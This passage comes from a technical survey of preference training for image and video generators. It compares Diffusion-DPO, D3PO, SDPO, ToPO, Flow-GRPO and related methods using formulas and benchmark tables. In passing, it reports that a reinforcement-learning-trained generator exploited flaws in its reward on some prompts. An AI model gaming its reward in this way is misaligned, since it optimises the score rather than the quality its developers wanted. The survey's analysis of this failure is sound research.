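D3PO (direct preference for denoising diffusion policy optimisation) carries DPO over to diffusion models differently, by treating generation as a series of decisions, as reinforcement learning does. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general scheme. The current noisy image is the state, and choosing the next, slightly cleaner image is the action. The diffusion model is the policy that makes this choice, and the reward comes only when the image is finished.

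Each action has a probability that is easy to calculate, so DPO's loss can be applied to single steps:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}\right)$$

The main practical difference is where the steps come from. *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes D3PO as generating two images from the same prompt and having people choose the better one. The model's real path to each image is therefore available, so noised pictures aren't needed in its place. However, the developer has to generate images, save the intermediate steps and collect new judgements, because an existing dataset of finished pictures doesn't contain the paths.

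D3PO has only one judgement per pair, so it has to treat every step towards the preferred image as better than the corresponding step towards the rejected one. That can't always be right, because a diffusion model works from coarse structure to fine detail. If the rejected picture has a good composition but a badly drawn hand, the early steps may have been good. Lamba and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether an early or a late step caused a fault in a picture. Diffusion-DPO has the same difficulty, since it applies the label for the finished picture to a randomly sampled noise level. Step-aware preference optimisation, another method that Sun and colleagues describe, uses a separate model to judge the intermediate steps.

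### Flow-matching models

Many newer image generators use flow matching instead of noise prediction. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, describe how such a model works. It learns a velocity, which gives the direction and speed at which a noisy image should change to become a clean one. Time usually runs the other way, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture, and the noisy image lies on a straight line between the two:

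$$x_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,x_{\text{image}}, \qquad v = x_{\text{image}} - \epsilon$$

For an image value of 0.5 and a noise value of −1, the correct velocity $v$ is 1.5 at every point on the line. Training minimises the squared difference between the correct velocity and the network's prediction.

To adapt Diffusion-DPO, a developer replaces the four noise-prediction errors with velocity errors. Fu and colleagues state that the same expression holds after this change. The rest of the loss, including the comparison with the frozen reference model, stays the same.

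The derivation needs more care than this suggests, because a flow-matching model normally generates by following its velocity from the starting noise without adding more randomness. Its steps are then deterministic, so they don't have the kind of probabilities that step 1 adds up.

The loss still makes sense because, for a given noisy image, the velocity and the noise can each be calculated from the other. The formulas above imply that $v = (x_t - \epsilon)/t$, so an error in the noise becomes an error 1/t times as large in the velocity. A developer could therefore convert the model into a noise predictor, run it with random steps and apply the original derivation. The velocity loss is the Diffusion-DPO loss with each squared error multiplied by $1/t^2$. That factor is 1.2 when $t$ is 0.9 and the image is nearly finished, 4 at the halfway point and 100 when $t$ is 0.1. With a constant coefficient,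 the velocity loss gives much more weight to very noisy images than the noise-prediction loss does.

### Where the image pairs come from

Diffusion-DPO trained on Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of image pairs. The data came from a web application in which users wrote prompts for images they wanted to see, then chose the better of two generated images or declared a tie.

ImageReward and HPS v2 instead relied on annotators, who compared several generated images for prompts they had not written. Their rankings can be split into pairs, as InstructGPT's were. Both names also refer to reward models trained on these judgements, and the equivalent for Pick-a-Pic is PickScore. Gu and colleagues found that these models' scores vary so little between images that they often understate visible differences.

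The pictures in these datasets came from the generators available at the time, so they are off-policy data for a newer model. This probably also makes step 3 of Diffusion-DPO less accurate, because noised pictures are a poorer substitute for the model's own paths when the model is unlikely to produce those pictures.

The quality of the preferred images matters most for plain supervised fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can greatly improve a model if the dataset's images are better than the model's own, and make the model worse if they are not. Image generators have often already trained on attractive pictures, so a preferred image from an older generator may be a poor example to imitate. In principle, DPO can still learn from a pair containing such an image.

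Preference pairs can also express a goal that needs no human judgement. Gu and colleagues built datasets in which the preferred images have a particular style, such as that of a sketch or a Van Gogh painting. A developer can then measure how closely the trained model's images match that style, which is cheaper and easier to reproduce than asking people which images they prefer.

Their method also gets more comparisons out of each dataset by comparing every preferred image in a batch with every rejected image, including those for other prompts. A batch of 8 pairs therefore gives 64 comparisons. It gives more weight to comparisons where the two prompts and images are similar, as measured by CLIP, a model that represents text and images in the same space. The idea is that people's taste in colour, lighting and composition carries over from one prompt to another.

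However, this departs from DPO's derivation, because the offset β log Z(c) cancels only between images for the same prompt. Giving more weight to similar prompts probably limits the error, since their offsets are more likely to be close, but the derivation does not guarantee this.

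## How well does it work for images and video, and what goes wrong?

Diffusion-DPO usually raises an image generator's scores, but only modestly. On an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, training the model to imitate the preferred images works better. Most of the evidence consists of automatic scores, which can miss serious faults. Training can also make the model worse at denoising both images in a pair, even as the loss improves. A single label also doesn't show which part of an image led to it. Developers of some recent generators still use DPO because it takes little compute, and add a smaller stage of reinforcement learning.

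### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL

Many experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL, two openly available image generators. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToPO*, tested published versions of both that other teams had trained on Pick-a-Pic. The table gives average scores from ImageReward, one of the reward models trained on human rankings of images:

| Test prompts | Generator | Original model | Fine-tuned on preferred images | Diffusion-DPO |
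|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic (500) | SD 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| PartiPrompts (1,632) | SD 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| HPDv2 (3,200) | SD 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Pick-a-Pic (500) | SDXL | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| PartiPrompts (1,632) | SDXL | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| HPDv2 (3,200) | SDXL | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.12 |

Diffusion-DPO improved the score in all six tests. Supervised fine-tuning did much better on SD 1.5 but made SDXL worse, presumably because the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic are better than SD 1.5's output but not SDXL's.

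The gains are smaller on tests of whether an image matches its prompt. GenEval uses an object detector to check that the right objects appear in the right numbers, colours and positions. Diffusion-DPO raised the average GenEval score from 43.8% to 45.9% for SD 1.5 and from 57.8% to 59.2% for SDXL, but SDXL got slightly worse at positioning objects (from 12.8% to 10.8%). On T2I-CompBench, which also tests prompts with several objects and attributes, SDXL improved from 0.453 to 0.497.

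Fu and colleagues tried Diffusion-DPO on Ovis-U1, a newer model with 3.6 billion parameters that both generates and edits images. Training it on about 33,000 pairs barely changed its scores, which went from 0.89 to 0.88 on GenEval and from 4.00 to 4.01 on an image-editing benchmark.

### What automatic scores can miss

PickScore learned from the judgements in Pick-a-Pic, the same dataset that most of these generators trained on. It may therefore reward a model for picking up quirks of that dataset. In tests by Fu and colleagues, the share of prompts on which Diffusion-DPO beat the original SD 1.5 depended heavily on the scorer:

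| Scorer | Diffusion-DPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 76.4% |
| HPS v2 | 69.5% |
| LAION aesthetic classifier | 66.9% |
| ImageReward | 63.5% |
| CLIP (match between image and prompt) | 57.5% |

The scorer trained on Pick-a-Pic gave the largest lead. That fits the suspicion but does not prove it, because the five scorers also measure different things.

Scores are hard to compare between papers too. On prompts from the HPS v2 collection, the original SDXL had a PickScore of 22.5 in tests by Xu and colleagues and 22.9 in tests by Fu and colleagues. Diffusion-DPO raised the score by 0.3 in the first paper and left it practically unchanged in the second. How the two teams generated their images, or which prompts they used, may therefore affect the scores as much as the training does.

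Scores for single images also don't measure variety. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to maximise the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model. Without a KL penalty, all the other quality and preference scores they checked rose as well. But the model's images converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical results. The team thinks the other scores failed to show any loss of quality because they overlap with PickScore.

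The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Kim and colleagues found that every preference method they tested increased this distance above the original model's 13.05. They attribute part of the increase to the models adapting to the kind of prompts used in training, rather than to a loss of quality.

Human judgements avoid some of these problems. Kim and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both ran human studies on SDXL. So did *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), which proposes SmPO. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) tested its method, Diffusion-DRO, on SD 1.5.

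| New method | Generator | What people chose |
|---|---|---|
| DDSPO (Kim and colleagues) | SDXL | DDSPO 42.9%, Diffusion-DPO 36.0% |
| ToPO (Xu and colleagues) | SDXL | ToPO over Diffusion-DPO 63.3%, with ties allowed |
| SmPO | SDXL | SmPO 72%, Diffusion-DPO 22%, MaPO (another variant) 3%, original model 3% |
| Diffusion-DRO | SD 1.5 | Diffusion-DRO over fine-tuning plus Diffusion-DPO 56.7% |

Each team found that its own method won, so the studies are more useful for judging Diffusion-DPO. In the ToPO study, 16 people compared images for 300 prompts without knowing which model had made them. They chose ToPO's images over the original SDXL's 66.0% of the time, hardly more often than they chose them over Diffusion-DPO's, which suggests Diffusion-DPO had improved SDXL only slightly.

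In the SmPO study, people picked Diffusion-DPO's image seven times as often as the original model's, which suggests a larger improvement, but the study had only six participants and 50 prompts. On SD 1.5, Diffusion-DRO beat the original model 75% of the time, but it beat the model trained with fine-tuning plus DPO only 56.7% of the time. Fine-tuning plus DPO therefore seems to have helped a good deal, though the study doesn't separate their effects.

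### When both images get worse

Diffusion-DPO has its own version of likelihood displacement, since its loss can improve while the noise-prediction errors on both images rise. With the coefficient of 100 from the earlier example, these two outcomes are equally good as far as the loss is concerned:

| Outcome | Change in error on preferred image | Change in error on rejected image | Margin | Loss |
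|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred image improves | −0.01 | +0.01 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Both images get worse | +0.01 | +0.03 | 2 | 0.13 |

Fu and colleagues found that the second outcome tends to happen in practice. When they trained SD 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO, the margin widened as intended, but the errors on both the preferred and the rejected images gradually increased. The damage became visible in long runs as oversaturated colours and texture artefacts. PickScore and HPS v2 rose early in training, then levelled off or fell.

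The cause is the gradient overlap described earlier for language models, which lets the push against the rejected image outweigh the push to improve the preferred one.

Diffusion-SDPO, the remedy that Fu and colleagues propose, reduces the push against the rejected image just enough to prevent this. Let $\nabla_w$ and $\nabla_l$ be the gradients of the errors on the preferred and rejected images, and let λ scale the push against the rejected one. A small training step of size η changes the error on the preferred image by approximately

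$$-\eta\,\big(\lVert\nabla_w\rVert^2 - \lambda\,\langle\nabla_w,\nabla_l\rangle\big)$$

This is zero or negative, as it should be, when λ is at most $\lVert\nabla_w\rVert^2/\langle\nabla_w,\nabla_l\rangle$. If the squared length is 4 and the overlap is 5, ordinary Diffusion-DPO (λ = 1) increases the error by η, and any λ up to 0.8 avoids the increase. If the overlap is zero or negative, λ doesn't need to be reduced.

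Calculating this limit exactly requires extra passes through the network. Fu and colleagues tried it, and each training step took 314 seconds instead of 183. Their standard method instead uses $g_w$ and $g_l$, the gradients of the errors with respect to the predicted noise, which training has to calculate anyway:

$$\lambda_{\text{safe}} = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\lVert g_w\rVert^2}{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle}$$

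Each of these gradients is the predicted noise minus the true noise. Because the shortcut is approximate, the setting μ, between 0 and 1, adds a safety margin. If the ratio is 0.8, a μ of 0.6 gives a λ of 0.32. The method caps λ at 1 and sets it to 1 when the overlap is zero or negative. With the shortcut, a training step takes 184 seconds, and the scores are nearly the same as with the exact calculation.

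The table shows the results on HPS v2 prompts, with PickScore multiplied by 100 to match the scale above:

| Training | SD 1.5: PickScore | SD 1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.88 | −0.05 | 22.90 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred images | 21.68 | 0.66 | 22.28 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 0.17 | 22.88 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with SDPO | 21.74 | 0.62 | 23.08 | 1.03 |
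| DPO-Positive | 21.44 | 0.37 | – | – |
| DSPO | 21.68 | 0.65 | 22.73 | 1.01 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 21.64 | 0.56 | – | – |
| MaPO | 21.24 | 0.33 | 22.93 | 0.97 |

SDPO greatly improves Diffusion-DPO on SD 1.5, but only to about the level of plain fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues set μ to 0.9 for this model, which cuts the push against the rejected image to a tenth of the estimated limit whenever the two errors overlap substantially. Training is then close to imitating the preferred image, which may explain the similar results.

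SDXL is a better test because imitation makes that model worse. SDPO still improved it, but only slightly. The gain was clearer on Ovis-U1, where the editing score rose to 4.11, compared with 4.01 for Diffusion-DPO. SDPO also made longer training safe on SD 1.5, where scores kept rising and then stabilised. All of these scores are automatic. SDPO's guarantee holds only for small steps, and it applies to the noise-prediction error rather than the quality of the finished image.

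### DSPO and Diffusion-KTO

Direct score preference optimisation (DSPO), which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, stays closer to how diffusion models originally learn. It trains the model's score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, towards the score of the images people prefer. According to Fu and colleagues, DSPO gives the preferred image increasing weight as training goes on. This may explain why, on SD 1.5, DSPO behaves so much like fine-tuning and SDPO adds little to it.

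Diffusion-KTO applies KTO to images, so it can learn from images individually labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. In the table, it scored far above Diffusion-DPO on SD 1.5 but below fine-tuning. People also preferred Diffusion-DRO to a model trained with both fine-tuning and Diffusion-KTO 66.7% of the time, a wider margin than over a model trained with both fine-tuning and Diffusion-DPO. This is weak evidence that developers who have paired data benefit from keeping the pairs together in training.

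### One label for the whole image

Suppose a model generates two images for the prompt "a robot with black visor and number 42 on its chest", and someone prefers the one with a legible number. Diffusion-DPO applies that judgement equally to the robot's pose, the lighting and the background, and at every noise level. Xu and colleagues, who give this example, argue that much of each update therefore trains the model on differences that had nothing to do with the choice.

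**Step-level methods** use a separate preference judgement for each denoising step. Step-aware preference optimisation (SPO) generates several possible next images from the same noisy image, and a reward model chooses the best and worst. The candidates share the same history, so any differences between them must come from that step. Unlike Diffusion-DPO, SPO has to generate images during training and needs a reward model that can judge noisy images. Later work uses the diffusion model itself as the judge, since it can already interpret noisy images.

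DDSPO, the method from Kim and colleagues described earlier, also sets a separate target for each step. They report that people modestly preferred its images to Diffusion-DPO's, but it increased FID less than the other preference methods they tested.

**Inversion-based methods** address a related problem, which is that training uses noised pictures in place of the model's own paths (step 3 of the derivation). They estimate the real path by running a deterministic version of the generation process backwards, from the finished image towards noise. The training signal then applies to steps the model might actually take.

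InPO (Lu and colleagues, 2025) and SmPO are two such methods. In tests by Xu and colleagues on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts, InPO scored 0.75 on ImageReward with SD 1.5, better than both Diffusion-DPO (0.25) and fine-tuning (0.64). On SDXL, the more accurate path didn't clearly improve the images, as InPO was about level with Diffusion-DPO, slightly ahead on ImageReward and slightly behind on PickScore.

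**Region-level methods** decide which parts of an image deserve the credit. Many of them rely on pretrained vision models, object labels or masks. Xu and colleagues' own method, token-oriented preference optimisation (ToPO), tries to find the important parts from the preference pair alone:

1. The frozen reference model predicts the noise in both images at four noise levels, with the same noise added to each.
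2. At every location, ToPO calculates how much the two squared errors differ. If they are 0.1 and 0.4, the gap is 0.3, regardless of which image people preferred.
3. The average gap at each location gives that location a weight, and the average at each noise level gives that level a weight.
4. The model's cross-attention, which links each word in the prompt to regions of the image, shows which words those gaps belong to. ToPO then raises the weight of regions linked to those words, so a difference in the number "42" should count for more than one in the background.
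5. Training uses Diffusion-DPO's loss with these weights. The human label still determines the direction of the update.

A small extra term in the loss also uses a blend of the two images as a reference point.

Xu and colleagues compared ToPO with Diffusion-DPO on SDXL in three pairs of matched runs. ToPO raised the average ImageReward from 0.93 to 1.03 and also did better on HPS v2 and CLIP, but it was slightly worse on PickScore and the aesthetic score. These results and the blind human study are reasonable evidence of an improvement.

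The SD 1.5 results look more impressive, with an ImageReward of 0.81 for ToPO against 0.25 for Diffusion-DPO, but they are harder to interpret. ToPO started from a fine-tuned model that already scored 0.64. Xu and colleagues say the matched Diffusion-DPO runs started from the same model, in which case DPO undid most of the benefit of fine-tuning. When they replaced ToPO's weights with uniform ones, the score was still 0.77, and when they instead removed the extra term, it barely changed. The weights therefore seem to account for only about 0.04 of the 0.56 gap.

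It is also unclear how much the placement of the weights matters. Randomly shuffling them lowered PickScore from 21.54 to 21.38, but shuffled weights still beat uniform ones (21.24). On ImageReward, shuffled weights did worse than uniform ones. Each figure comes from a single run.

In a separate test, ToPO gave words for colours, shapes and textures 26% to 40% more weight than other words when the prompt tested that attribute. It gave no significant extra weight to words for numbers of objects or spatial relations, which image generators often get wrong. ToPO also depends on noise prediction and cross-attention, so it would need changes to work on flow-matching models.

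### Reinforcement learning for image generators

Reinforcement learning can train an image generator on any score that a program can calculate, without pairs. But GRPO, the algorithm described earlier for language models, is awkward to use with a flow-matching model because the model's steps are normally deterministic. Training therefore explores few alternatives, and calculating the probability of each step takes a lot of computation.

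Liu and colleagues solve this in Flow-GRPO by adding random noise at every step and adjusting the velocity so that the images at each noise level keep the same overall distribution. Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution, so its probability is easy to calculate. Too little noise slows learning, and too much ruins the images, so they get no reward.

Generating the images is the main source of extra computation. Flow-GRPO reduces it by using 10 denoising steps in training and the usual 40 afterwards. The training images are worse, but good enough to compare with one another, and training became more than four times as fast with no loss of final reward. Even so, generating a group of eight images takes at least 80 network predictions, before any training on them. Diffusion-DPO generates no images during training and needs four predictions to train on a pair.

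Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately for three goals. For GenEval, the reward came from the benchmark's own checks on objects, colours and positions. For text in images, it depended on how many characters were wrong, so a sign that should say "HELLO" and says "HELO" would earn 0.8. The third reward was PickScore. They also measured image quality with a separate model called DeQA, which gave the original generator 4.07:

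| Trained for | Original score | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty | DeQA with penalty | DeQA without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 63% | 95% | 95% | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| Correct text | 59% | 92% | 93% | 4.06 | 3.66 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.41 | 4.22 | 4.16 |

The KL penalty prevented most of the damage to image quality and barely reduced the task scores. In the PickScore run, it also prevented the collapse in variety described above. But it slowed training, and the model still exploited flaws in the reward on some prompts.

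Flow-GRPO's rise from 63% to 95% on GenEval is far larger than any gain Diffusion-DPO achieved, but the two results are not really comparable. The generators were different, and Flow-GRPO was trained on prompts from GenEval's own templates, with GenEval's checker as the reward. Diffusion-DPO was trained on general human preferences, without those prompts or that checker.

Flow-GRPO's improvement carried over to other tasks. The model's score for spatial relations on a version of T2I-CompBench rose from 0.285 to 0.545, although its score for textures fell slightly. After training on prompts with two to four objects, it drew five or six objects correctly 48% of the time, up from 13% before training.

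Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO beat Flow-DPO, the version of DPO for flow-matching models, by a large margin, even when Flow-DPO trained on newly generated images. In language models, by contrast, Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO roughly matched GRPO. Liu and colleagues developed Flow-GRPO, so their result needs an independent test. If it holds up, training Flow-DPO on newly generated images will not be enough on its own to match Flow-GRPO.

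DanceGRPO, also from May 2025, brought GRPO to image and video generators. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) cites several successors that address the weaknesses of these methods. MixGRPO combines random and deterministic steps to save computation, TempFlow-GRPO addresses the timing of the training signal, and DiverseGRPO tries to preserve variety. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses older images instead of generating new ones for every update. It corrects for their age with importance sampling, which reweights them by how likely the current model is to produce them. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with models that generate an image in only a few steps.

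Flow-GRPO gives every step in generating an image the same advantage, just as DPO applies one label to all of them, so credit assignment remains a problem in reinforcement learning too. Reinforcement learning does have the benefit of scoring images that the current model produced, along the steps it actually took to produce them.

Another method, from Ouyang and colleagues, avoids retraining the generator. They start from the same optimal policy as DPO and show that a diffusion model can sample from it if each denoising step includes a correction based on the expected reward. They train a small separate network to estimate this correction. For generators that make an image in one step, they report results comparable to fine-tuned models with at least 60% less computation. A naive version of the correction produced artefacts when it was strong, so their method needs an extra training term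 to keep the correction smooth.

### DPO in recent image and video systems

Two technical reports from 2025 describe generators that use both DPO and GRPO. Alibaba's Qwen-Image first went through supervised fine-tuning on images that annotators had selected for clarity, detail and realism. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), its developers then did most of the preference training with DPO and used GRPO only for small refinements, because DPO needs less computation. DPO trains a flow-matching model on one step at a time and scales well with offline data, whereas GRPO has to generate images throughout training and score them with a reward model.

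The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar plan, with a DPO stage followed by about 500 steps of GRPO. The GRPO stage used fewer denoising steps per image to save time. It also used the DPO model as its reference model, so the KL penalty kept the final generator close to that model. Olmo 3 and other language models also put DPO before reinforcement learning.

DPO's savings in computation should matter more for video than for images. Liu and colleagues note that video takes far more computation to generate, so reinforcement learning needs much more of it to produce fresh samples. A reward for video also has to balance realism, smooth motion and coherence. Several teams have instead applied DPO to video, with methods such as VideoDPO, from December 2024, and Flow-DPO, from a 2025 paper on improving video generation with human feedback. Liu and colleagues also cite SkyReels-V2,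 a model for generating long films, as an example of offline preference training.

The results above are all for still images, so they don't show how well DPO works for video. The single-label problem is likely to be worse for video, because one judgement covers many frames as well as many denoising steps. If people prefer a clip for its smooth motion even though a face is distorted in a few frames, DPO will also train the model towards the distorted face.
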